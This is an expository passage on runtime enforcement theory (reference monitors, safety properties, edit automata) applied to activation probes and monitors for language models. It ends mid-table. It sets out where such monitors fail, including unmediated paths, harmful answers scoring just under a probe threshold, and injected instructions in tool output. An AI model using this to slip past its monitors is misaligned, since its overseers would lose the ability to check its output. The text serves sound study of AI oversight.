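# Reference monitors and runtime enforcement applied to neural network activations

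## Language models, activations and reference monitors

A reference monitor is the part of a computer system that checks each security-relevant operation, such as a program's attempt to read a file, before it goes ahead. The idea dates from the early 1970s, and researchers have since developed a theory of which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it, and which rules such a monitor cannot enforce however well it is written. Researchers and AI companies now build roughly similar monitors for large language models. These monitors read activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it produces text, and use them to block or change an answer.

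A program that reads a model's activations while the model writes can be useful if it catches harmful text most of the time, but a guarantee has to hold on every run, including runs that an attacker has carefully set up. What such a monitor can guarantee depends partly on how the model produces text and on when the monitor can read the activations or intervene.

### How a transformer produces text

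Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Models differ in how they split text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token gets a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

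A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Within each layer, attention brings in information from other token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (a small neural network) processes each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) proposed a description of this process that much later work has adopted. Each layer computes a result from the vector it receives and adds that result to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the token's original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. What one layer adds remains in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

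An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. The residual stream after layer 20 contains everything the first 20 layers have passed on at that position, but nothing that later layers will compute from it. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first fifty tokens of a text determine the activations at those fifty positions. A monitor can therefore treat these activations as a record that later tokens will not change.

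After the last layer, unembedding turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and normalisation turns the scores into probabilities. The whole computation from input to probabilities is called a forward pass. Ordinary software outside the network then draws the next token from those probabilities, which is called sampling (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). Operators can adjust sampling with a temperature setting, which sharpens or flattens the distribution, and with top-k and top-p rules, which limit the candidate tokens (*Transformer Explainer*, 2024). The software appends the chosen token to the input and runs the network again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can lead to many different answers.

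Generated text reaches the user only when the serving system, the software that runs the model for many people at once, sends it out. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Security Modules*, identify this release of text as the operation to protect. A service can hold the whole answer until generation ends, or it can send each token as it is generated. Streaming is more pleasant for the user, but if a monitor detects a problem at token 200, the first 199 tokens have already been sent.

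| Moment | What a monitor can read | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt arrives | The user's text | Refuse before the model runs |
| During a forward pass | Activations at chosen layers and positions | Alter a vector before later layers read it |
| After unembedding | Probabilities for the next token | Rule out some tokens, or force the answer to end |
| Token chosen but not released | The text so far and the activations behind it | Withhold the text, or send a fixed refusal instead |
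| Text released | The same | Stop the rest of the answer |

*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in that can read or alter the internal states of models running in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine. "Passive programming" saves chosen internal states without changing generation, while "active programming" alters those states as the model runs. Passive programming can still support blocking, but only if something holds the output back until the analysis has finished.

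Altering an activation can change the output in specific ways. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". They run a similar prompt about the Eiffel Tower and copy the layer 20 activation from the word "Tower" into the same layer of the Colosseum run. The model then predicts "Paris". Such experiments show which information a model uses. Most monitors only read activations, which shows what information is present but not whether the model uses it.

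### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

The simplest reading tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one fact or behaviour from activations. A linear probe, in the form that *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses, multiplies an activation *h* by a table of fitted weights *W*, adds a constant *b*, and treats *Wh* + *b* as its scores. To train one, researchers collect activations from, say, harmful and harmless conversations, label them, and fit the weights that best separate the two groups. In one demonstration, Ko and colleagues apply a probe to AI agents, models that act through software tools. The probe reads the activation at the last token of the prompt and estimates, before the agent acts, the probability that the agent's next action will follow an instruction hidden in a tool's output.

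A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that represents an activation with a few active features, and it needs no target behaviour in advance. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes an SAE that maps an activation *h* with *D* entries to a code *z* with *K* entries, one per feature, and then reconstructs an approximation of *h* from *z*. *K* is much larger than *D*, and nearly all the entries of *z* are zero. Training favours a close reconstruction and few active entries, and it leaves the language model unchanged. Many of the resulting features respond to a single concept, which people identify by looking at the inputs that activate the feature most strongly. A monitor's rule can then set a threshold on a chosen feature. Because the reconstruction is only approximate, a rule over features cannot react to information the SAE dropped.

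Steering changes a model's behaviour by changing its activations during generation, without changing its weights. The simplest version adds α*v* to the residual stream at one layer, where *v* is a direction and α sets the strength, and the remaining layers process the shifted vector. According to *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), a common way to find *v* is to contrast the average activations of two groups of examples, such as honest and dishonest answers.

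Steering one behaviour can change others, and *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tries to predict which ones and in which direction. Steering can also move the target behaviour the wrong way. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites earlier work by Tan and colleagues, which found that this happens on 30 to 50% of inputs with a vector made by the standard contrastive method. The software added the vector exactly as instructed on those inputs too, so applying a vector correctly does not guarantee the intended behaviour.

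### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported on behalf of an expert panel that the commercial systems of the day offered no adequate defence against a malicious user who could write programs. The panel proposed checking every reference that any program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson presents the list as a matrix, borrowed from a paper by G. Scott Graham and Peter Denning. Each row is a subject (a user or a program), each column is an object such as a file, and the cells hold privileges such as READ and WRITE.

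Suppose Alice runs a program that tries to read the payroll file. The program has no direct access to the disk, so it must request the file from the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. The kernel identifies Alice as the user running the program and looks up the cell in her row and the payroll column. If the cell contains READ, the kernel copies the file's contents into the program's memory. Otherwise, it returns an error. Linux makes this check through the Linux Security Modules framework, just before the kernel accesses the file.

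Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking. First, it must be tamperproof, since a program that could edit Alice's row would make the lookup worthless. Second, it must always be invoked, which security engineers also call complete mediation. If programs can also get the payroll data by reading raw disk sectors, or through a backup program that skips the lookup, then checking ordinary reads protects very little. Anderson counts any program that runs with the check suspended as part of the security apparatus, so it must meet the other requirements itself. Third, the mechanism must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) equates this requirement with being able to prove the mechanism correct.

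The report describes a real system that fails all of these requirements. On the Honeywell HIS 635, a hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, and most of GCOS III ran with the register's check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. GCOS III could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 or 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyze completely. To show that the system did not resist tampering, Anderson mentioned only that several penetration exercises had succeeded.

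Anderson was also sceptical of break-in tests as evidence that a system is secure. When a "tiger team" of hired attackers gets in, its employer learns of a flaw, but a failed attempt leaves the system's security unknown. He knew of no team that had yet failed. The same limit applies to activation monitors, whose builders mostly report how many attacks from a test collection got through. A low number shows that the monitor stops most of those attacks, which falls well short of what Anderson meant by certifying a system.

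The requirement that a reference monitor be small leads to the idea of a trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that a system's security depends on. A bug in any of it could break the policy. "Trusted" means that the system has to rely on these components, whether or not they are trustworthy. For Alice's file read, the trusted computing base includes the processor's memory protection, the kernel, and the login program that verified her identity. A proof can sometimes justify this trust. For example, researchers have proved that the C code of seL4, a small kernel, meets its specification.

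An activation monitor's probe may be only a few thousand numbers and one multiplication, which anyone can check. But Zhang and colleagues also have to trust the serving engine and the language model itself, because the model's forward pass produces the evidence. They assume that nobody has compromised the model, which is reasonable for a company guarding its own servers. Even so, the trusted computing base includes a network of billions of weights, and nobody can analyse such a network as completely as Anderson required.

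### Policy and mechanism

Looking up an entry in the matrix is a mechanism, while the entries themselves are a policy. *HYDRA* (Wulf, Cohen and colleagues, 1974) describes an operating-system kernel built at Carnegie Mellon University around this separation, so that people designing systems on top of it could set their own rules. The paper puts the distinction as "protection is a mechanism; security is a policy". *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) similarly describes a reference monitor as taking the policy it enforces as a parameter. Even a flawless kernel will therefore let the wrong person read the payroll file if an administrator types READ into the wrong cell.

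Fred Schneider showed that if a monitor can only halt a program, it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules for which any violation is evident by some definite point in the run. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that checks what AI agents do with their tools, relies on this result.

A file access rule can directly describe the behaviour people care about. If the rule restricts reads of the payroll file, the kernel can check each read. Rules for an agent's tool calls, where *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) places its checks, are similar because each call names an operation and its arguments. An activation is an unlabelled list of numbers, so a monitor has to enforce a rule about those numbers instead. In Zhang and colleagues' running example, an operator wants no answers that give working instructions for breaking into computer systems. The monitor might enforce "refuse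 if the probe's score at layer 24 passes this threshold", and it can apply that rule without error while a harmful answer scores just under the threshold. Zhang and colleagues separately test whether the serving system applies the rule as written and whether the rule detects the behaviour.

Much of the confusion about what activation monitors can promise comes from running the two together. Four questions help to keep them apart in any particular case:

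- Which events does the monitor see? A kernel sees each request to read a file. An activation monitor sees vectors at the layers and positions its designers chose, and a behaviour that leaves no readable trace there escapes it.
- What may it do about them? It might end the run, hold back text, alter a vector and let the model continue, or only write to a log for someone to read later.
- Which policy does it enforce exactly? The honest answer refers to events the monitor sees, such as a score, a threshold or a direction in activation space. Words like "harmful" or "deceptive" do not belong in it.
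- How does that policy relate to the behaviour people want? For the payroll file a glance at the matrix nearly settles it. For a probe it takes measurements on the model in question, and a proof that the monitor's code is correct contributes nothing to them.

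## What a monitor that can only stop a system can enforce

Some monitors can only stop a program, not change what it does. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider derived a limit on the rules such a monitor can enforce. His argument assumes very little about the program or the monitor's design, so it also applies to a monitor that reads a model's activations and stops the model partway through an answer.

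### Traces, policies and execution monitors

Schneider represents one run of a program as a trace, which is a sequence of steps. A step can be a machine instruction, a call to the operating system or, for a language model, the release of a token. Traces can be infinite, because programs such as web servers have no built-in end. Most programs have many possible traces, since different inputs lead to different runs. Σ denotes the set of all possible traces of a program.

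In Schneider's definition, a security policy is a yes-or-no test on Σ, the set of all runs a system can produce. The test must apply to the whole set because some policies cannot be checked from a single run. For example, a policy may require that a program's public output not depend on its secret input. If the program prints 7 when the secret is 42, an observer cannot tell whether the 7 depends on the secret without seeing what the program prints when the secret is different.

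Schneider defines an execution monitor as a mechanism that observes only the steps of the current run, including the one the program is about to take, and terminates the program if that step would violate the policy. Reference monitors and firewalls work this way. The definition excludes compilers that analyse code to find out what a program might do later or on other inputs, because they have more information than the current run provides. It also excludes tools that rewrite a program before it runs.

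### Three conditions on an enforceable policy

Since an execution monitor has only the current trace to go on, it must apply some test *p* to single traces. The policy *P* that it enforces then has to take this form:

*P*(Σ) is true exactly when *p*(σ) is true for every trace σ in Σ.

A policy of this form is a trace property. The rule about secret input and public output does not have this form. It comes from an exercise in *Execution Monitoring*, lecture slides from Aarhus University about programs that read and write on a secret and a public channel.

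Another rule in the exercise is that the program must copy everything it writes on the public channel to the secret one. A single trace is enough to check this, but there is a different problem. Suppose the program has just written 5 on the public channel and has not yet made the copy. If it stops there, perhaps because it crashes, the run has broken the rule. The monitor cannot count on the copy being next, because it has no information about the future. So it has to reject this beginning, along with all the runs that would have gone on to comply. A monitor can enforce a policy exactly only if this never happens:

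If *p*(τ) is false for a finite trace τ, then *p*(τσ) is false for every σ that could follow it.

In other words, a rejected beginning stays rejected, whatever comes next.

The last condition follows from the fact that a monitor has to step in at some particular moment. Every trace that fails the test must already have failed it after finitely many steps:

If *p*(σ) is false, then *p*(σ[..*i*]) is false for some number *i*, where σ[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of σ.

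The rule that a program must eventually stop does not meet this condition. Only an infinite trace breaks the rule, and at any point the monitor has seen only a finite trace, which would satisfy the rule if the program stopped there.

If a trace violates a policy that meets all three conditions, some finite beginning of the trace already violates it, and nothing that follows can repair the violation. A policy for which this is true of every violating trace is called a safety property. Schneider proved that no execution monitor can enforce a policy that is not a safety property. "Safety" is a technical term here and has no connection with harm. For example, "the program never prints the letter *e*" is a safety property.

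The last rule in the Aarhus exercise, no public output after secret input, passes all three tests. Once the program writes to the public channel after reading a secret, the run has broken the rule, and no later step can undo the violation.

### Safety and liveness

A liveness property, the counterpart of a safety property, requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines it as a property for which every finite beginning of an execution has some continuation that satisfies it. Examples in the paper include termination and guaranteed service, where every request eventually gets a response. A monitor never has grounds to stop a program for violating a liveness property, because the good thing might still happen.

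Many rules that people care about combine a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "Answer the customer's question without revealing another customer's address" requires a system never to reveal the address (safety) and eventually to answer (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property can be split this way. Given a property *P*, let the safety property *S* contain every trace whose finite beginnings can each be extended into a trace in *P*. Let the liveness property *L* contain every trace except those that are in *S* but not in *P*. The traces in both *S* and *L* are exactly those in *P*.

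*S* is a safety property because a trace falls outside it only when some beginning of that trace cannot be completed into a trace in *P*. *L* is a liveness property because every beginning can be continued into a trace in *L*. If a beginning can be completed into a trace in *P*, that trace is also in *L*. If it cannot, every continuation lies outside *S* and is therefore in *L*.

A monitor that can only stop the program can at best enforce the *S* part. In the customer service example, it can stop the model from sending out the address, but it cannot make the model answer the question.

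### Security automata

Schneider describes enforceable policies with security automata. A security automaton has a set of states *Q*, including one or more initial states, and a set of input symbols for the events it monitors. A transition function δ(*q*, *s*) gives the states the automaton may move to from state *q* on symbol *s*. The automaton keeps a set of current states, which starts as the set of initial states. At each symbol, it replaces this set with all the states that δ gives for that symbol from any state in the set. If the new set is empty, the automaton rejects the trace.

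His first example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a state called "no file read". There, a FileRead event moves it to a second state, "file read", and any other event leaves it where it is. In "file read", the automaton has no permitted move for Send, and every other event leaves the state unchanged.

The automaton accepts the trace Send, FileRead, Compute, FileRead. It permits the first Send because the program has not read a file yet. The first FileRead moves the automaton to the "file read" state, which has moves for both Compute and FileRead. If the last event were Send instead, the automaton would reject the trace, because "file read" has no move for Send.

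To turn this into a monitor, the system runs the automaton alongside the program and passes it each step the program is about to take. The step goes ahead if the automaton has a move for it. Otherwise, the system terminates the program before it sends the last message.

Schneider points out that this depends on complete mediation, so every way of sending a message has to produce a Send event. *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* (Hublet, Basin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a gap. In 2022 an attacker stole the personal data of about a third of Australia's population from the telecommunications company Optus. Optus had an access control mechanism, but a coding error meant that an old interface never invoked it. Hublet and colleagues suggest the rule may have been that only authenticated users get API access. A monitor could enforce this rule on every API-access event it received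 and still miss the theft, because requests through the old interface never reached it as API-access events.

### The same automaton with probe scores

This becomes a monitor for a language model if we change only the events. Suppose a serving system holds each new token until a probe has scored the activations that produced it. For each token, the automaton reads a Score event and then, if the system is about to send the token to the user, a Release event. A score of 0.7 or more replaces FileRead, and Release replaces Send. The automaton starts in the "open" state and moves to "closed" on a score of 0.7 or more. In "closed", it has no permitted move for Release.

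| Token | Probe score | State after the score | What happens at Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | Open | The system sends the token |
| 2 | 0.31 | Open | The system sends the token |
| 3 | 0.27 | Open | The system sends the token |
| 4 | 0.84 | Closed | No permitted move, so the answer ends |

The user sees three tokens. Even if the model could have produced a fifth token scoring 0.40, the user would not see it, because the automaton has no transition from "closed" back to "open". This is the condition that a rejected beginning stays rejected. If the automaton reopened whenever the score fell, the system could send token 5, but it would then be enforcing a different rule, about each token's own score.

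Recent monitors for language models have this form. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes one that raises an alarm at the first step where a score falls below a fixed threshold, with low scores indicating danger. The alarm then stays on, and halting generation is one of several possible responses. *LEMON* (2026) presents a monitor of attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. After the model samples a token, the monitor either releases it or withholds it and ends the answer.

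A monitor that predicts harm still obeys the ban on looking ahead, because it bases its prediction only on what has happened so far. To catch harmful dialogue early, the monitor in *AERIC* (2026) computes a score for future hazard from the model's activations on the prompt and the tokens so far. Two runs that are identical up to token 50 therefore get the same score at token 50, even if they end differently. AERIC also smooths its scores over time, so its automaton needs more than two states to store the running average. Schneider's definition allows even infinitely many states, although a real computer has finite memory.

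### Access control, information flow and availability

Schneider applied his theorem to three broad kinds of security policy, including access control. Access rules are safety properties because a run breaks one at the moment the program attempts a forbidden operation, and no later step can undo the attempt.

Information flow policies restrict what people can infer about secrets from a system's behaviour. They are not trace properties, because whether information flows from one variable to another depends on the values they take in other possible runs, and so cannot be determined from one run alone. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) notes that the same limit applies to monitors that check AI agents' actions.

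Whether availability is a safety property depends on how the policy is worded. A policy that nobody waits forever for a resource is not a safety property, because any finite wait could end at the next step. In 1984 Virgil Gligor instead defined availability with a maximum waiting time. A limit of, say, 30 seconds makes the policy a safety property, because a longer wait violates it at a definite moment and no later event can undo the violation.

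An execution monitor cannot enforce a limit, in seconds, on how long a user waits for a resource. When a user has nearly reached the limit, the monitor can only terminate the program, and time keeps passing. Schneider observes that the policy becomes enforceable if it counts execution steps instead of seconds, because terminating the program also stops the count. This formally satisfies the policy, although the user never gets the resource.

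His electronic commerce example has the same weakness. Once a customer has paid, the rule forbids the seller to do anything except deliver the service. A monitor can enforce this rule, but a seller who does nothing also complies. Similarly, a monitor that can only end a model's answer can prevent a wrong answer but cannot make the model produce the right one.

### Soundness, transparency and stricter rules

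In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) require a monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it lets through obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the policy. Precise enforcement, their strictest version, also requires each permitted step to go ahead before the monitor processes the next one.

Soundness is easy to get without transparency. A monitor that blocks all output satisfies "never reveal the address" and almost any other prohibition. Ligatti and colleagues required both properties and proved the converse of Schneider's result. If a program might produce any sequence of actions, a monitor that can only halt it can precisely enforce every safety property and no others. Their model assumes that the monitor can observe every relevant action and always stop it in time.

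Ray (2026) proved a similar theorem in *What Can Be Enforced?* for gates that check an AI agent's tool calls before they take effect. A gate can be sound and transparent for exactly those safety policies that its memory and rule language can represent, provided it gets correct answers to the questions in the policy. Ray's example is an assistant that handles email and payments. A daily limit on transfers needs only a running total and a reliable clock. But a rule against emailing personal information to strangers depends on judging whether a message contains any, and a classifier will sometimes get this wrong.

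The probe automaton is sound and transparent for its rule, which concerns scores and releases. It is sound because it never releases a token once a score has reached 0.7, and transparent because it releases an answer unchanged if every score stays below 0.7. It therefore also releases a harmful answer unchanged if the scores stay below that threshold.

Two execution monitors watching the same program can enforce both of their policies if a step goes ahead only when both permit it. An operator could use one probe for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons, each with its own threshold. Neither can weaken the other, because stopping additional runs never violates a safety property. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) uses this approach inside the Linux kernel, with one small automaton for each clause of a policy, and treats the policy as violated as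 soon as any clause is.

Mistaken stops also combine, though. If ten probes each wrongly stop 1% of harmless answers, together they can stop up to 10%.

When a monitor cannot enforce a policy exactly, it can enforce a stricter one. If every run that satisfies rule *P′* also satisfies rule *P*, a monitor for *P′* prevents every violation of *P*. Schneider notes that execution monitors sold as protection against information leaks have to work this way. For example, a rule against public output after secret input keeps secrets off the public channel, but it also stops a program that reads a password and then prints "hello". At the extreme, a rule that forbids every run prevents every violation of any policy of this kind, but it makes the program useless.

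Lowering a probe's threshold makes its rule stricter in the same way. With a threshold of 0.3, the automaton in the table would stop at token 2, and any answer it let through would also pass at 0.7. But the lower threshold prevents every harmful answer only if each one's score reaches 0.3 before the system outputs the harmful part. If scores range from 0 to 1, a threshold of 0 would prevent them all, but it would also stop every harmless answer.

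Ray found that a strict gate can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In tests of an agent with 7 billion parameters, 45 of 949 attacks (4.7%) succeeded without a gate. The strict gate cut this to 4 attacks (0.4%), but it blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%. A more permissive gate blocked 12% of calls and left task completion almost unchanged at 24%, but 30 attacks succeeded, and the reduction was not statistically significant.

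### Safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce

Schneider's theorem gives only a necessary condition. A monitor of this kind cannot enforce a policy that is not a safety property, and it cannot enforce some safety properties either, as the 30-second limit shows. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) includes a further requirement, which Mahesh Viswanathan had already made explicit, that an algorithm be able to determine whether any given finite trace passes the test.

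Even when that condition holds, a monitor may lack a suitable way to intervene. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a policy that no program may terminate. A run violates this policy at a definite moment, but a monitor that can only terminate programs would itself cause a violation by intervening. A rule that no answer may end before giving a warning creates the same problem. If the model starts on something dangerous without the warning, cutting the answer off breaks the rule, and letting it continue may be worse.

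The monitor may also detect a violation too late to prevent it. In another of their examples, a service lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. A program signals that it has finished with the resource, the service lends it to a second program, and then the first program uses it again. The monitor can detect the violation at that point, but two programs already have the resource. To prevent this, the monitor would have had to determine, when the first program sent its signal, whether that program would ever use the resource again, and no algorithm can determine that for every program. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's theory partly by separating the events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

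### More information than one run

Mechanisms with more information than an execution monitor can enforce policies that are not safety properties. Ligatti and colleagues consider a rule that a program must close all its open resources before it exits. This is not a safety property, because a trace that ends with a file still open breaks the rule, but the program could repair this by closing the file. If code inserted at each exit already closes everything, a monitor designed to rely on that code can let the program open files, because no complete run will leave one open.

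Rewriting the program can enforce still more policies. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a secret file whose existence must be hidden from untrusted programs. The policy requires a program to behave exactly as it would if the file did not exist, and no execution monitor can enforce it. But a tool can modify the program so that directory listings omit the file. This prevents a program from reacting to the file and doesn't change the behavior of one that would have ignored it, so the tool doesn't need to determine which kind of program it is modifying.

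No algorithm can determine in advance, for every possible program, whether it will ever overwrite the part of a disk that starts the computer. A monitor doesn't need to predict this, because it can stop the program when it is about to write there. This is much of the appeal of monitoring a neural network that is too large to analyse completely.

A language model's monitor can fall inside or outside Schneider's class, depending on how the operator uses the model. *AERIC* limits its monitor to what the current run has already produced and rules out any additional forward pass, which keeps the monitor within the class. If an operator also runs the model on an altered prompt and compares the results, the monitor has information about an alternative run, and Schneider's theorem no longer applies to it.

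## Monitors that edit, see only part, or cannot stop every step

Schneider's monitor can only end the run, and his proof that it enforces nothing beyond safety properties depends on this. Later researchers studied monitors that can also change what a program does, monitors that cannot prevent some events, and filters that have less time to compute than the system they guard.

### Suppressing and inserting actions

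In the theory of Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor receives the actions a program attempts and outputs the actions that take effect. A truncation automaton can pass an action on or halt the program, much as Schneider's monitor does. A suppression automaton can also drop an action and let the program continue, while an insertion automaton can add actions of its own. An edit automaton can do all of these things, so it can replace an action by dropping it and inserting another.

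How much editing adds depends on how closely the monitor must follow a compliant run. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker proved in *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002) that under precise enforcement, which allows no delay, even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties if the program might attempt any sequence of actions. For example, a monitor cannot precisely enforce the earlier rule that a program must close its files before it exits. It has to let the program open a file at once, and if the program then stops, the monitor receives no further action to respond to and the file stays open.

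A monitor can act before a program exits if the program signals that it is about to stop. Bauer and colleagues consider programs that always attempt a special "stop" action before they exit, so an insertion automaton can close an open file first. A language model gives a similar signal when it generates a special token to end its answer. A monitor could respond to that token by adding a missing disclaimer.

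Effective enforcement is less strict. The output must have the same meaning as the compliant run, but the monitor does not have to output each action as the program takes it. For example, closing a file twice may mean the same as closing it once, and the order in which a program opens two files may not matter. The system's designers have to decide which runs count as equivalent.

### Holding actions back until a run complies

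A monitor can delay actions if it doesn't have to keep pace with the program. An edit automaton can suppress each action, report to the program that the action succeeded, and output the whole held sequence once it complies with the rule. Database transactions are similar in that they take effect completely or not at all.

Bauer and colleagues illustrate this with a market that sells apples. A customer who takes *n* apples must pay for them, either beforehand or as the next action. The monitor holds whichever action comes first, taking or paying, until the other occurs, and then outputs both together.

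| The customer attempts | What takes effect | What the monitor then holds |
|---|---|---|
| pay(3) | Nothing yet | pay(3) |
| browse | browse | pay(3) |
| take(3) | take(3), then pay(3) | Nothing |
| take(2) | Nothing yet | take(2) |
| browse | A warning | Nothing |

The customer gets three apples and pays for them. The monitor cancels the attempt to take two more, because the customer did not pay next. A truncation automaton could not enforce this rule, because halting the customer at take(2) would also stop people who were about to pay, and halting the customer later would leave the apples unpaid for. The edit automaton does not enforce the rule precisely either, because it delays the payment and reverses the order of paying and taking. Its enforcement is effective only if the market treats the two orders as equivalent.

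In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) identified the rules this method can enforce when programs may run forever, which they call infinite renewal properties. Under such a rule, an endless run complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings comply. A compliant endless run therefore keeps reaching points where it could stop without breaking the rule, and at each one the monitor can output everything it is holding. The empty run must also comply, and an algorithm must be able to check any finite run.

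Every safety property is an infinite renewal property, but so are some liveness properties. One example is the rule that any program that acts must eventually carry out an audit. The monitor holds back all the program's actions until the program attempts the audit, so a program that never attempts one has no effect.

The monitor still cannot enforce other liveness properties. Suppose a program must eventually close every resource it opens, and it opens 1, opens 2, closes 1, opens 3, closes 2, opens 4, and so on forever. It eventually closes each resource, but after its first step it always has at least one open. A monitor that holds back the program's actions until no resource is open would hold back this compliant run forever.

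A serving system could use the same method on text. Suppose any answer that states a drug dose must also include an overdose warning. A monitor that can only cut answers off may act after the dose has been sent, which would prevent the warning from following. An edit automaton could hold the text from the dose onwards and release it when the warning appears. If the model generates its end token first, the monitor could add a standard warning or discard the held text. The monitor still needs a classifier to recognise doses and warnings, and that classifier can make mistakes.

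### Actions that a monitor cannot fake

The method fails when the program needs a real response from outside. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and waits for the reply. The monitor cannot just simulate sending the email, because no reply would come, and it cannot undo a real send. The monitor also cannot insert some actions. If two parties must exchange signed documents and one refuses, a monitor without that party's private key cannot supply the missing signature.

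Text is easier to hold back than most actions. A model continues from the tokens it has already generated, whether or not the user has received them, so a delay does not affect the rest of the answer. Holding back an agent's tool call is more disruptive because the agent usually needs the result before it can choose the next call. Ray uses the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can enforce this rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate that must allow or block each call immediately cannot enforce it, because the gate cannot reverse a payment that is never confirmed and would sometimes block one that the agent was about to confirm.

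The theory of edit automata also assumes that the program's attempted actions are fixed. But blocking an agent's call can change what the agent attempts next. Ray shows that one may therefore not be able to tell how well a gate will work from records of an agent running without it. A monitor that alters activations affects the model even more directly, because later layers and tokens depend on the altered vector.

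### Withholding the chunk that completes a pattern

A monitor can enforce simple rules about text exactly, with no edit other than a refusal at the right moment. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a monitor for answers streamed to the user in chunks of arbitrary length. Each rule is a pair of text patterns that must not both appear anywhere in an answer. The monitor checks each chunk before releasing it, and if the chunk would complete a pair, the monitor withholds it and ends the stream.

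The difficulty is that a chunk can end in the middle of a word. Frost's demonstration rule forbids the whole words "color" and "shape" in the same answer:

| New chunk | Is "color" present? | Is "shape" present? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | Yes, so far | No | Release |
| "s " | No, the word is "colors" | No | Release |
| "color " | Yes | No | Release |
| "shape" | Yes | Yes, so far | Withhold |

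A monitor that permanently recorded the first match would be wrong after the second chunk. Frost's monitor therefore keeps provisional matches separate from those that later text cannot undo. Frost proved that this monitor, which is faster than rescanning the whole answer whenever a chunk arrives, makes the same decision as a full rescan at every chunk boundary up to the first block. The proof covers every rule in a defined pattern language and every way of dividing the text. He also ran 101,653 test cases on the production rules, in two programming languages, and found no mismatches.

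Despite the proof, the way the text is divided into chunks can still affect the user. If the last chunk had been "shapes", the monitor would have released it, because "shapes" is not the forbidden word. When "shape" and "s" arrive separately, the monitor blocks the answer before it receives the "s". Both outcomes are correct under a rule about the text received so far, but blocking the answer is a mistake under a rule about the finished answer.

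Frost, who founded the company that makes the monitor, claims only that the monitor follows its declared patterns. It misses paraphrases and look-alike letters, and it cannot retract harmless-looking chunks it released before the pattern was complete.

### Controllable and only-observable events

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides events into controllable ones, which a monitor can prevent by terminating the system, and only-observable ones, such as the tick of a clock, which it can see but not prevent. If an only-observable event would break the rule, the monitor can detect the violation but cannot stop it.

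They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- The system must deliver within three time units of a request, unless it stops in the meantime.

Clock ticks and failures are only-observable, while logins, requests and deliveries are controllable. Both rules are safety properties in the usual sense.

A monitor can enforce the login rule by counting ticks after the failure and refusing every login until enough time has passed, even though it cannot prevent the failure.

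The monitor cannot enforce the delivery rule, or the earlier 30-second limit, because it cannot stop the clock. Suppose the system receives a request and three ticks follow with no delivery. The run still complies because the delivery might come before the next tick, so a transparent monitor has to allow it. If the next event is a fourth tick, which the monitor cannot block, the run breaks the rule. Refusing the request would not help, because that would also stop runs in which the system delivers on time.

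Basin and colleagues turned this into a stricter definition of safety. Every run that breaks the rule must have a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into compliance, and that beginning must not end with an only-observable event. The login rule passes because a login, which the monitor can prevent, completes every violation. The delivery rule fails because a delivery could still prevent the violation until a tick completes it, and the monitor can only observe ticks.

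They proved that a monitor can enforce a rule if and only if the rule meets this definition, the empty run complies, and an algorithm can decide whether any given finite run is the beginning of a compliant one. Schneider had given only necessary conditions.

Designers can sometimes determine whether a rule is enforceable before they build a monitor. If a finite-state machine describes the rule, an algorithm can check enforceability and construct the monitor, though the check can be very slow for large machines. If the rule needs a machine with an unlimited stack, no algorithm can determine enforceability in every case.

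### Streaming and text already released

In a streamed answer, the release of a token is controllable, meaning that the monitor can block it. A probe score is only-observable, because the network has already computed the activations when the monitor receives the score. The monitor can therefore enforce a rule about scores and releases only if the event that completes a violation is always a release.

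| Rule | Event that completes a violation | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|
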